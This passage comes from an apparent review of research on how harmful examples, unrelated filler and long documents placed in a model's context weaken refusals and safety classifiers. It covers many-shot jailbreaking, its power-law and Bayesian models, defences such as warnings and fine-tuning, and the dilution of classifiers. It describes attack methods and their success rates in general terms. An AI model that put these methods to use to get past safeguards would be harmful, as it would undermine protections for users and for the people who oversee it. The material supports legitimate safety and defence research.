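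On real models, they used a set of harmful requests and three personality tests to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but their weight still rose close to its maximum once the context contained enough examples. On this reading, the training suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

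That reading depends on the Bayesian formula. Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law fitted about as well as a logistic curve and two power laws, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The alternatives included those that earlier researchers had used for the many-shot effect, the growing tendency to copy a behaviour as the context holds more examples of it. On the artificial data, Arora and colleagues also fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law predicted better, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it. A fitted "prior" may not correspond to anything that training changes separately from knowledge.

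### Evidence that accumulates more slowly

Both formulas treat the hundredth example as though it counted for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let each further example count for less. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash, their log-odds after $N$ examples are

$$b+cN^{p}+am,\qquad 0<p<1$$

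where $b$ is the starting value and $c$ sets the strength of the evidence. The last term covers activation steering, in which researchers add a vector of size $m$ to the network's internal state to push it towards a trait. Steering shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, much as a different prior would.

They fitted the formula to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main task, they asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 earlier answers in character as, for example, a narcissist. On Llama, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The predicted number of examples at which the model switched to answering in character had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual number.

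The slower growth matters for the claim that rarity offers little protection. Without steering, the takeover happens at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{c}\right)^{1/p}$$

If $p$ were 0.5, doubling the required change in log-odds would quadruple the number of examples needed, whereas in the main theorem of Wolf and colleagues it at most doubles the length of text needed. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if $\beta$ shrank as the text grew. Rare behaviour may therefore be harder to elicit than the worked example suggests, although the number of examples needed still depends on the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is.

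Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected close to 100% success within 128 examples. Their formula describes average behaviour better than individual responses. They measured only very short answers, either "Yes" or "No" in the character tests and one of three sentiment labels in another task. A context that changes a one-word answer might not change a model's behaviour over a long response.

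### Whether language models are Bayesian

If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner should make the same prediction whatever order they come in. Its prediction should also stay the same on average if it generates an example itself and adds it to the context. This second condition is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of it in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such violations reduce predictive accuracy measurably but need not refute the Bayesian account as a whole. The predictions they examined were closer to the Bayesian answer than to one based only on observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

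This dispute matters more for Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law than for Wolf and colleagues' Behavior Expectation Bounds. The Bayesian law assumes that examples are interchangeable, so a strong effect of order would undermine it. The reweighting rule in Behavior Expectation Bounds is ordinary conditional probability, which holds for any model that assigns probabilities to texts, even one that is sensitive to order. The framework's weak points are its assumptions that the model has a persistently bad part and that $\beta$ does not shrink as the text grows.

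### Unrelated text and ordinary conversations

The proof applies to text typical of the bad part. A recipe or a page of tax law is presumably about as probable under one part as under the other, so it adds nothing to the log-odds, however long it is. If unrelated filler weakens refusals in practice, there must be another cause.

One possible explanation is dilution, in which a safety-relevant part of the context has less effect as its share of the whole shrinks. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, assumes that the network averages the concepts in a prompt, so a harmful concept among $k$ others produces a safety signal of $\delta/(k+1)$ instead of $\delta$. With four other concepts, the signal is a fifth as strong. However, attention can keep most of its weight on one part of a long text, so this assumption may not hold. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability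 of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, that training shapes behaviour only on inputs like those it covered.

The theorem also does not show that ordinary use produces the dangerous text. People who ask for help with a spreadsheet rarely write as the bad part would, and every helpful reply is evidence for the good part. A long hostile exchange could shift the model toward the bad part, but the proof gives no estimate of how often this happens. Some failures are also hard to explain in terms of characters. Marks and colleagues discuss strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply, although no character seems more likely to comply after reading them. They suggest that the strings disrupt the network so that the response opens with agreement, which makes a compliant continuation the best prediction.

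### Whether training can bring α to zero

The theorem needs $\alpha$ to be above zero. For a base model this is plausible, since its training data contain bad behaviour, and *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives a statistical bound which implies that a strong base model can reproduce it. Safety training might then remove it, but a common form of training cannot do so in a single step. Developers often reward good responses while penalising divergence from the original model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out the ideal result, in which each response $y$ has a probability proportional to

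$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ the reward and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so a response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. It can become extremely rare, though. If bad responses earn 10 points less and $\tau$ is 0.1, their odds fall by a factor of $e^{100}$. At a $\beta$ of 6, that would add about 17 sentences to the guaranteed length.

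Yet $\alpha$ can be zero even when every bad sentence is possible, because the bad part has to keep a fixed share of the probability however long its text becomes. Suppose a model has at least a 10% chance of writing a good sentence next, whatever the context. Its chance of writing $n$ bad sentences in a row is then at most $0.9^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. If a part that always misbehaves had a share $\alpha$ of the model's probability, that chance could never fall below $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be zero. The theorem can't apply to any bad part that misbehaves more than 90% of the time, because no context makes this model misbehave that often.

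Developers could therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by training models to recover from bad text in every context, even if the models could still produce it. Current models may lack this ability if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why it would.

### What a mixture implies about the first tokens

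In the mixture account, the opening of a response is evidence like any other text, but unusually strong. Suppose the good part opens with agreement 1% of the time and the bad part 99% of the time. An agreeing opening then adds $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of the bad part. If the context left the log-odds at −6, the opening raises the bad part's weight from 0.25% to about 20%. If a more harmful context had already brought the log-odds to 0, the weight rises from 50% to 99%.

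Like Qi and colleagues' account, the mixture account therefore implies that the first tokens matter a great deal. But if alignment is shallow, the context should have little further effect once those tokens are fixed. In a mixture, a more harmful context should produce worse responses even then, unless the first tokens alone determine the outcome.

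## Experiments that add examples of bad behaviour

The mathematical accounts imply that the effects of examples of bad behaviour should accumulate, with little visible change at first and a large one later. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by putting up to a few hundred examples in the context and recording how behaviour changed. They used five models from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, a small open model.

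Each example was a question with a bad answer, presented as an earlier exchange between a user and the assistant, although the model being tested had not written any of the answers. Consumer chat apps did not let users insert such exchanges, so the results apply to models accessed through developer interfaces and don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

The experiments used three kinds of task: harmful requests in four categories, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the examples answered with insults. On harmful requests, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 had a consistent effect. The table gives the model's harmful-response rate.

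| Examples in the context | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Every row used the same final questions, so easier questions don't explain the rise. The rates were still climbing in the longest contexts, which held nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults took fewer examples, and their rate passed 50% at about eight. All five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time after more than 128 examples. Some of the team repeated the experiment with separate code and 200 requests from a public benchmark, and Claude 2.0 answered 31% of them harmfully after 128 examples.

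### The power law

A harmful-response rate of zero can hide a large change in probability. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gives to one particular harmful answer. They found that the average negative logarithm of this probability after $n$ examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

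A lower value means a more probable answer. $C$ sets the starting height, $\alpha$ sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate, and $K$ is the floor that it approaches. Here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the bad part's share as in the mixture proof, and $K$ is not the efficiency in Arora and colleagues' formula. When $K$ is zero, plotting the value with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ and a height that depends on $C$, which is why researchers call $\alpha$ the exponent and $C$ the intercept.

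In an invented case with $C=10$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $K=0$, the value after one example is 10, so the typical probability of the answer (the geometric mean, since the law averages logarithms) is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. After 32 examples the value is 3.5 and the probability is about 0.03. After 256 examples the value is 1.9 and the probability is 0.15. The probability grows more than 600-fold over the first 32 examples, but a tester who counted harmful answers would see a change from 0% to about 3%.

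Bigelow and colleagues saw the same contrast in their character tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of answering in character rose slowly at first, then quickly as it passed about 50%, and then levelled off.

The law describes the probability of one exact wording of a response. For full-length answers to harmful requests, Anil and colleagues measured negative log-probabilities in the hundreds, because the values for all the tokens add up. Any single wording therefore remains extremely improbable, even when the model usually gives some harmful answer. The law describes how fast a model adapts to the examples, but it can't be converted directly into a harmful-response rate.

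The exact formula is also less certain than the general trend. A version with one more constant, which makes the curve level off when there are very few examples, fitted some of the data better. Arora and colleagues found that a Bayesian curve fits about as well as a power law.

### Why training delays the effect without ending it

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed as Claude 2.0 went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely when there were few examples. Neither reduced the exponent, so each further example had as much effect as before. The table extends the invented example to show why this matters.

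| Invented case | Probability after 1 example | After 32 | After 256 | Examples needed to reach 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C=10$, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.00005 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 256 |
| $C=15$, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.0000003 | 0.005 | 0.06 | about 990 |
| $C=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.003 | about 17 million |

Raising $C$ from 10 to 15 makes the answer about 150 times less likely after one example, but it multiplies the number of examples needed to reach any given probability by only $1.5^{1/0.3}$, or about 3.9. Cutting the exponent to 0.1 leaves the probability after one example unchanged, but makes the number of examples needed for a likely harmful answer impractically large. Raising the floor $K$ would also give protection, however many examples the context held. With $K=5$, the probability could never exceed 0.7%. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in $K$ during training.

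A delay may be enough for a model with a short context window, but the longest windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million in little more than a year, far more than a factor of 3.9.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, which alone might raise the measured intercept. Anil and colleagues adjusted for this by varying the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the whole distribution. The adjustment accounted for only a small part of the rise.

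They also trained a model specifically to resist bad examples, using contexts of up to ten examples, good and bad, all followed by a harmless response. In tests with up to 30 examples, harmful answers were again less likely with few examples in the context, but adding bad examples raised their probability about as fast as before. Reinforcement learning on similar contexts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. After enough supervised training, however, adding harmless answers to the context no longer made the next harmless answer more likely, probably because the model already gave such answers without them.

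### Harmless tasks follow the same law

The performance of the base model behind Claude 2.0 followed power laws on six ordinary question-answering tests, including trivia and logic problems. This suggests that the many-shot effect is an instance of in-context learning. If so, developers who weaken the effect might also weaken in-context learning, which users want.

Anil and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that would produce such a law. Suppose an attention head takes a summary of each example and averages the summaries. With $n$ randomly chosen examples, the average misses its long-run value by an error that may go in any direction. These errors cancel out to a first approximation. What remains depends on their variance, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the expected probability of the harmful answer is

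$$\mathbb{E}[p_n]\approx p_\infty+\frac{c}{n}$$

where $p_\infty$ is its limit and $c$ a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. Fitted exponents differ between models, so the mechanism is at best part of the explanation, and nobody on the team checked for it in a real network.

The insult task is also relevant to whether safe behaviour depends on the first tokens of a response. An aligned model has no reason to refuse a harmless question about buying a guitar, so the examples were replacing a polite answer. The many-shot effect can therefore occur even when the model wouldn't have refused. For harmful requests, the role of the first tokens is still unclear, because every example shows the assistant both starting to comply and carrying on. Anil and colleagues summed the log-probabilities over the whole answer. Breaking them down by position would show whether the examples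 mainly change the opening or also make later tokens more likely.

### Model size and the variety of examples

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and so needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. Anil and colleagues expected the effect to get worse as models grew. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, however, size changed the floor but not the exponent on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. This pattern did not hold on the psychopathy test.

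Later results don't show larger models doing worse. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 32 harmful examples before requests from a public benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.5% of the requests harmfully and Qwen 2.5 7B 39.5%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are presumably much larger. The large models also had different safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Adding examples still had some effect on large models, with the rate rising to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

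The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. When Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on deceptive requests, examples from only the discrimination category had no effect, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Most other categories followed a similar pattern, although mismatched examples were usually somewhat less effective than matched ones.

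The failed narrow examples also serve as a rough control for length. Their contexts were long and full of harmful answers in the assistant's turns, yet the model still refused, so neither length nor harmful content was enough by itself. The control is only rough because Anil and colleagues did not match the contexts token for token, and length mattered more in experiments with unrelated text.

### Warnings and refusals added to the context

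Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of text that a developer can add to the context as a defence against harmful examples. With 205 harmful examples and no defence, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses 61% of the time. Putting 20 questions with refusals before the harmful examples lowered the rate only to 54%. Putting a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%, and the warning worked about as well with fewer harmful examples. The researchers did not measure whether the warning had drawbacks, such as making the model wrongly refuse requests.

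If examples act as evidence, it makes sense that 20 refusals had little effect against 205 bad answers. But the number of examples can't explain what Chen and colleagues found when they added one refused request to contexts with 32 harmful examples and varied its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the beginning, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's request. The warning that worked for Anil and colleagues also had a part at the end, and that part may have produced most of the effect.

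Chen and colleagues explain their result by treating each example as a small training step. On this view, 32 harmful examples push the network's representation of the request towards compliance, and the refusal pushes it back with unusual force:

$$\Delta Z\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the shift in the representation of the request. The explanation doesn't account for why the same refusal should fail at the beginning, because the sum doesn't depend on order. Attention in these models also runs only backwards, so text placed after a request cannot alter how the network represented it. The final refusal must act on the response directly, for example by making another refusal the most natural next text. That would fit the idea that the opening decides the outcome, but a general preference for recent text would have the same effect.

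The side effects were small. Llama's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test, and its scores on mathematics and long documents fell by less than half a point. The size of the benefit is less certain because the undefended rates are inconsistent. Qwen's undefended rate at 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a separate test, where it reaches 39.5% only at 256 examples. The difference between 58.0% and 4.2% for Llama is too large for such a discrepancy to explain, though it comes from a single small model.

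### Training that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a different conclusion about training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts. Some were contexts full of bad examples that ended with the assistant behaving properly, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. They tested the fine-tuned model with up to 48 examples from four datasets, two of which were not used in training.

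At the maximum length, the untrained model responded appropriately to 54–79% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset and the judge. After training, this rose to 96–99%. For insults, it rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. The slope for insults also rose, from −0.013 to 0.001, where zero means that further examples make no difference. In one of the new datasets, the slope became positive, so more bad examples made a bad answer slightly less likely.

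In another dataset, training made the slope flatter, but it stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the variety of dialogue labels in their training texts, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The number of examples used in training may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts of up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. Their flat slope within the trained range doesn't show that it would stay flat beyond it. They point out that the earlier slopes stayed constant into the hundreds of examples, but those slopes came from models without their training. Repeating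 the test with several hundred examples on a model with a longer context window would settle much of the disagreement.

Their training also gives some evidence that a developer need not sacrifice in-context learning. The trained model learned a new task from examples, labelling strings of ones and zeros, as well as the original did. It scored about the same on a general conversation test (7.73 out of 10, against 7.85) and refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. In long, harmless conversations, however, two judge models preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of cases and the trained model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce this loss.

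They also tested a filter that removes the special labels for the assistant's turns from text a user supplies. With 48 examples from the dataset where the untrained model had done worst on harmful requests, the filter alone raised appropriate responses from about 55% to 99%. It helped much less with insults, where one judge rated 27% of responses appropriate and the other 46%. The apparent author of the examples therefore seems to matter, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small may have failed to recognise the filtered text as a dialogue. A larger model might follow it more easily and benefit less from the filter.

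### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. It is less clear whether a few narrow examples in the context can cause the same effect. Claude 2.0 refused deceptive requests after being shown examples of discrimination, which suggests that narrow examples sometimes can't.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in a 2026 forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, that even harmless examples changed a model's behaviour broadly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his daily habits and favourite music. After about six facts, half of the model's answers to questions about its identity matched Hitler. A judge model also scored its answers to five unrelated questions, on subjects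 such as ruling the world and gender roles, for good values on a scale of 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to about 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts.

The size of the change depended on the model and the questions. GPT-4.1 took on the identity in about 90% of answers, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74, partly because many questions were unlikely to bring out the character. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, taken from an earlier study of fine-tuning, produced essentially no change with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the facts must point to a character the model already represents well.

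In a reader's similar experiment, Llama remarked that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues, who had seen the same thing, replied that the effect is "largely role-play". Role-play is weaker evidence of a general loss of good behaviour, since the model may voice a villain's opinions only because it has inferred that the user wants a performance. Their questions asked for opinions and wishes, not dangerous help, so the scores don't show whether the model would have stopped refusing harmful requests.

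Examples of good behaviour could partly reverse a character learned in fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts and then filled its context with ordinary answers from an AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes.

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) give a further reason not to assume that context and fine-tuning work alike. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice and found that the models misbehaved most on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Harmfulness did not depend on distance in this way when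 they used prompts to give a model an evil character, but those prompts set the character directly, without worked examples. A closer comparison would put the same insecure code in one model's training data and another model's context, then ask both the same unrelated questions.

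## Experiments that add unrelated text

If the mixture account is right, unrelated text should not affect refusals. Since 2025, several teams have surrounded harmful requests with unrelated text to test whether length alone weakens safety. Their results conflict. Most of these experiments changed something besides length, and long contexts also make models worse at harmless tasks, so a change in the refusal rate can be hard to interpret.

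### Harmless filler in place of harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or meaningless placeholder Latin. They ended each context with one of 50 harmful requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused when no filler came first. In some models, harmless or meaningless filler led to at least as many harmful responses as harmful examples did. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters most.

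However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because every context also opened with an instruction meant to elicit harmful answers. The table gives harmful-response rates for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column comes from a separate test with a plain instruction to be helpful.

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Eliciting instruction, harmful examples | Eliciting instruction, harmless examples | Plain instruction, harmful examples |
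|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 250 | 47% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| 64 | 16,000 | 1% | 33% | 2% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 85% | 33% | 78% |

A single harmless exchange raised the rate from 3% to 83%. It added only about 250 tokens, so length is very unlikely to be the reason. Adding more harmless exchanges lowered the rate to zero, but it rose again when the context was full. The first exchange may have made the eliciting instruction more effective by showing an assistant that answers what it is asked. Later exchanges may then have weakened the instruction by putting more text between it and the request. If so, intervening text can weaken a harmful instruction as well as a protective one.

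Under the plain instruction, even harmful examples had little effect until the context was nearly full. With 256 examples, the rate did not exceed 10% in any of the six main models. With 512, it jumped to 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 78% in Llama 3.1 70B, but was 22% and 4% in the two larger Qwen models and zero in the two smaller Llama models. Kim and colleagues did not test harmless filler with the plain instruction, which would have been the most informative combination, because they always paired filler with the eliciting instruction.

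The paper's best evidence that length matters comes from a test that varied the size of the harmful examples. In Qwen 2.5 7B, with 128 examples, the rate of answers judged harmful was 2% when the examples took up about 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 92% at 128,000. When the context was full, the rate was 92% with 128 examples, 87% with 512 and 64% with 2,048. For this model, the amount of text mattered more than the number of examples. But the effect appeared only at the limit of the context window, where a model may be failing in other ways. The judge model was also instructed to treat agreement as a strong sign of harm, so it could have counted a willing but useless answer as harmful.

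Training may explain why harmless examples sometimes had more effect than harmful ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples raised the rate and harmless ones did not, as the mixture account predicts. The instruction-trained version was less susceptible to harmful examples than the base version but more susceptible to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot contexts. Harmful examples are therefore a weak baseline for this family, and harmless filler could have more effect than they do even if its own effect is modest.

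The results also differ from those of Anil and colleagues, who found that a varied set of harmful examples affected Claude 2.0 but a narrow set did not. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety. They suggest that the models may already have seen their examples, which came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had generated new ones. The eliciting instruction could also explain the difference, since it applied to every kind of request and may have supplied the breadth that narrow examples lack. The topic of the examples did matter: with the context full, the rate in Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% after examples about discrimination to 100% after examples about crime.

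### Relevant and irrelevant documents

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They paired 1,543 risky requests with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words, and tested 16 models, mostly from 2024. Every model gave safe responses less often with the document than without it. GPT-4o's rate of safe responses fell from 74% to 40%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 90% to 78%.

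Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Each short case needed only one safe response. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were. A model with an independent 70% chance of responding safely each time would score only 49% on the long cases.

Lu and colleagues also ran a smaller test that controlled for length. They paired 400 of the requests with random words, a document on another subject or the original document, all of the same length. The two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models they tested were all least safe with the original document, while random words and irrelevant documents had similar effects. The content of the context therefore affected safety even when length was fixed, though much less for the Llama models than for the GPT-4o models.

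They then varied the length of the documents, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. In the GPT-4o models, safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while in the Llama models it kept falling as the text grew. The early drop may occur because a document on the subject makes a harmful request look like an ordinary reading task. The document may also supply material that the model would not have produced on its own.

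*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that irrelevant filler had much less effect than related text, and that the position of the request mattered.

LongSafetyBench, from a separate 2024 paper also called *LongSafety*, has ten multiple-choice tasks of up to 32,000 tokens. Closed commercial models generally did better on it, but open models could match or beat them after fine-tuning on long safety examples. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from gaps in safety training and is not an unavoidable result of length. But choosing the right option is easier than writing a safe response, so the improvement may not fully carry over to written responses.

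### Padding an agent's context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook material related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. To keep the tasks within the models' abilities, they used only the versions with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

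The four models behaved differently when random tokens followed the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high at every length Hadeliya and colleagues tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell slightly at first, then jumped near the limit of its context window.

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract reports a drop from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports that it halved from 80%, which would leave it near 40%.

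In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task separates the instructions from the actions, and that models rarely see such gaps in training. The experiment measured how well the agents carried out the tasks, so this result does not establish which position is safer.

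### Why falling competence confuses refusal rates

An agent that refuses fewer harmful tasks after padding does not necessarily do more harm, because it may fail at the tasks it attempts. Grok 4 Fast, for example, scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 20. After padding, it refuses 10 and fails at the other 90. Its refusal rate has fallen by 70 percentage points, but it does less harm.

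A rise in refusals is also ambiguous, because an agent that has lost track of its task may say that it cannot help, and a judge may count this as a refusal. As GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, its score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to a third of its starting value. The harmful score ended about a third lower than it would have if it had also halved. The model may have become somewhat more cautious, but most of this fall matches its general decline. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

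The results for different types of padding are consistent with this. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and lowest when it was descriptions of other tasks. Fiction may simply have interfered least with the model's ability to do the tasks.

A few refusals came only after the agent had called at least one tool, and in Grok 4 Fast these made up a larger share of refusals as the context grew. These late refusals can still fit the idea that safety depends on the first tokens of a response, because an agent starts a new response after each tool result and may refuse at the beginning of it. They also show that an agent can stop partway through a harmful task, though by then it may already have gathered information or taken other steps.

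### Dilution against absolute length

Safety classifiers are separate models that label a chatbot's input or output as safe or unsafe. They allow a cleaner test of why longer text causes problems, because they don't have to carry out a task. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them, counting different strictness settings separately. They placed short safe and unsafe passages inside neutral Wikipedia text.

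As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard-7B's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 84% to 69%. The share of safe passages labelled correctly fell by just 1.3 points on average. Most of the classifiers increasingly labelled everything safe rather than labelling passages at random, as one would expect if they were missing the unsafe part.

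Adding filler changes two things at once. The text becomes longer, and the unsafe passage becomes a smaller share of it. If the passage has $w$ words and the whole text has $L$, that share is

$$s=\frac{w}{L}$$

A 200-word passage makes up 80% of a 250-word text but only 0.6% of a 32,000-word text. To separate the effect of this dilution from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues also padded the text with copies of the unsafe passage. The text still grew, but all of it was unsafe, so $s$ stayed close to 1.

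| What fills the space | Detected at 250 words | Detected at 32,000 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If the two effects add up, absolute length accounts for about 18 points of the loss and dilution for the other 33. This split is approximate because repeating a passage gives a classifier many chances to detect it, which could hide some of the effect of length. But a text made of copies is also unlike what people normally write, which may cause additional errors.

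Two further results support dilution. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the unsafe passage, the detection rate on a set of long texts rose from 48% to 70%. Cutting long texts into pieces and checking each piece separately also removed most of the decline with length in a score that combines missed detections and false alarms. Detection also fell with filler other than encyclopedia articles, by 41 points with real chat transcripts, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

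The attention weights showed the same pattern. As the text became 128 times longer, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five with neutral filler, but did not fall with copies. Dilution therefore occurred in these networks, but it was probably weaker than it would be if they averaged everything equally, which is the assumption in *RAPO*'s model of dilution.

It is less clear that dilution weakens a chatbot's refusals in the same way. A classifier fails if it overlooks the unsafe passage, but dilution leads a chatbot to give a harmful answer only if the model still understands the request well enough to fulfil it while becoming less sensitive to the signs that it should refuse. This is more likely when the harmful purpose is spread across the text than when a user states the request plainly at the end of a conversation.

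### Harmful aims that a model must infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared how models respond to a harmful aim when it is stated outright and when they must infer it from scattered information. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without filler and with text from books padding the context to 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. They counted a response as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim.

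| Harmful aim | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred from scattered information | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Without any filler, having to infer the aim lowered the average rate of safe responses by 45 points. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by 13 more, and nearly all of that drop came within the first 16,000. Length therefore worsened a weakness that already existed. Steady dilution would probably have caused a larger drop between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

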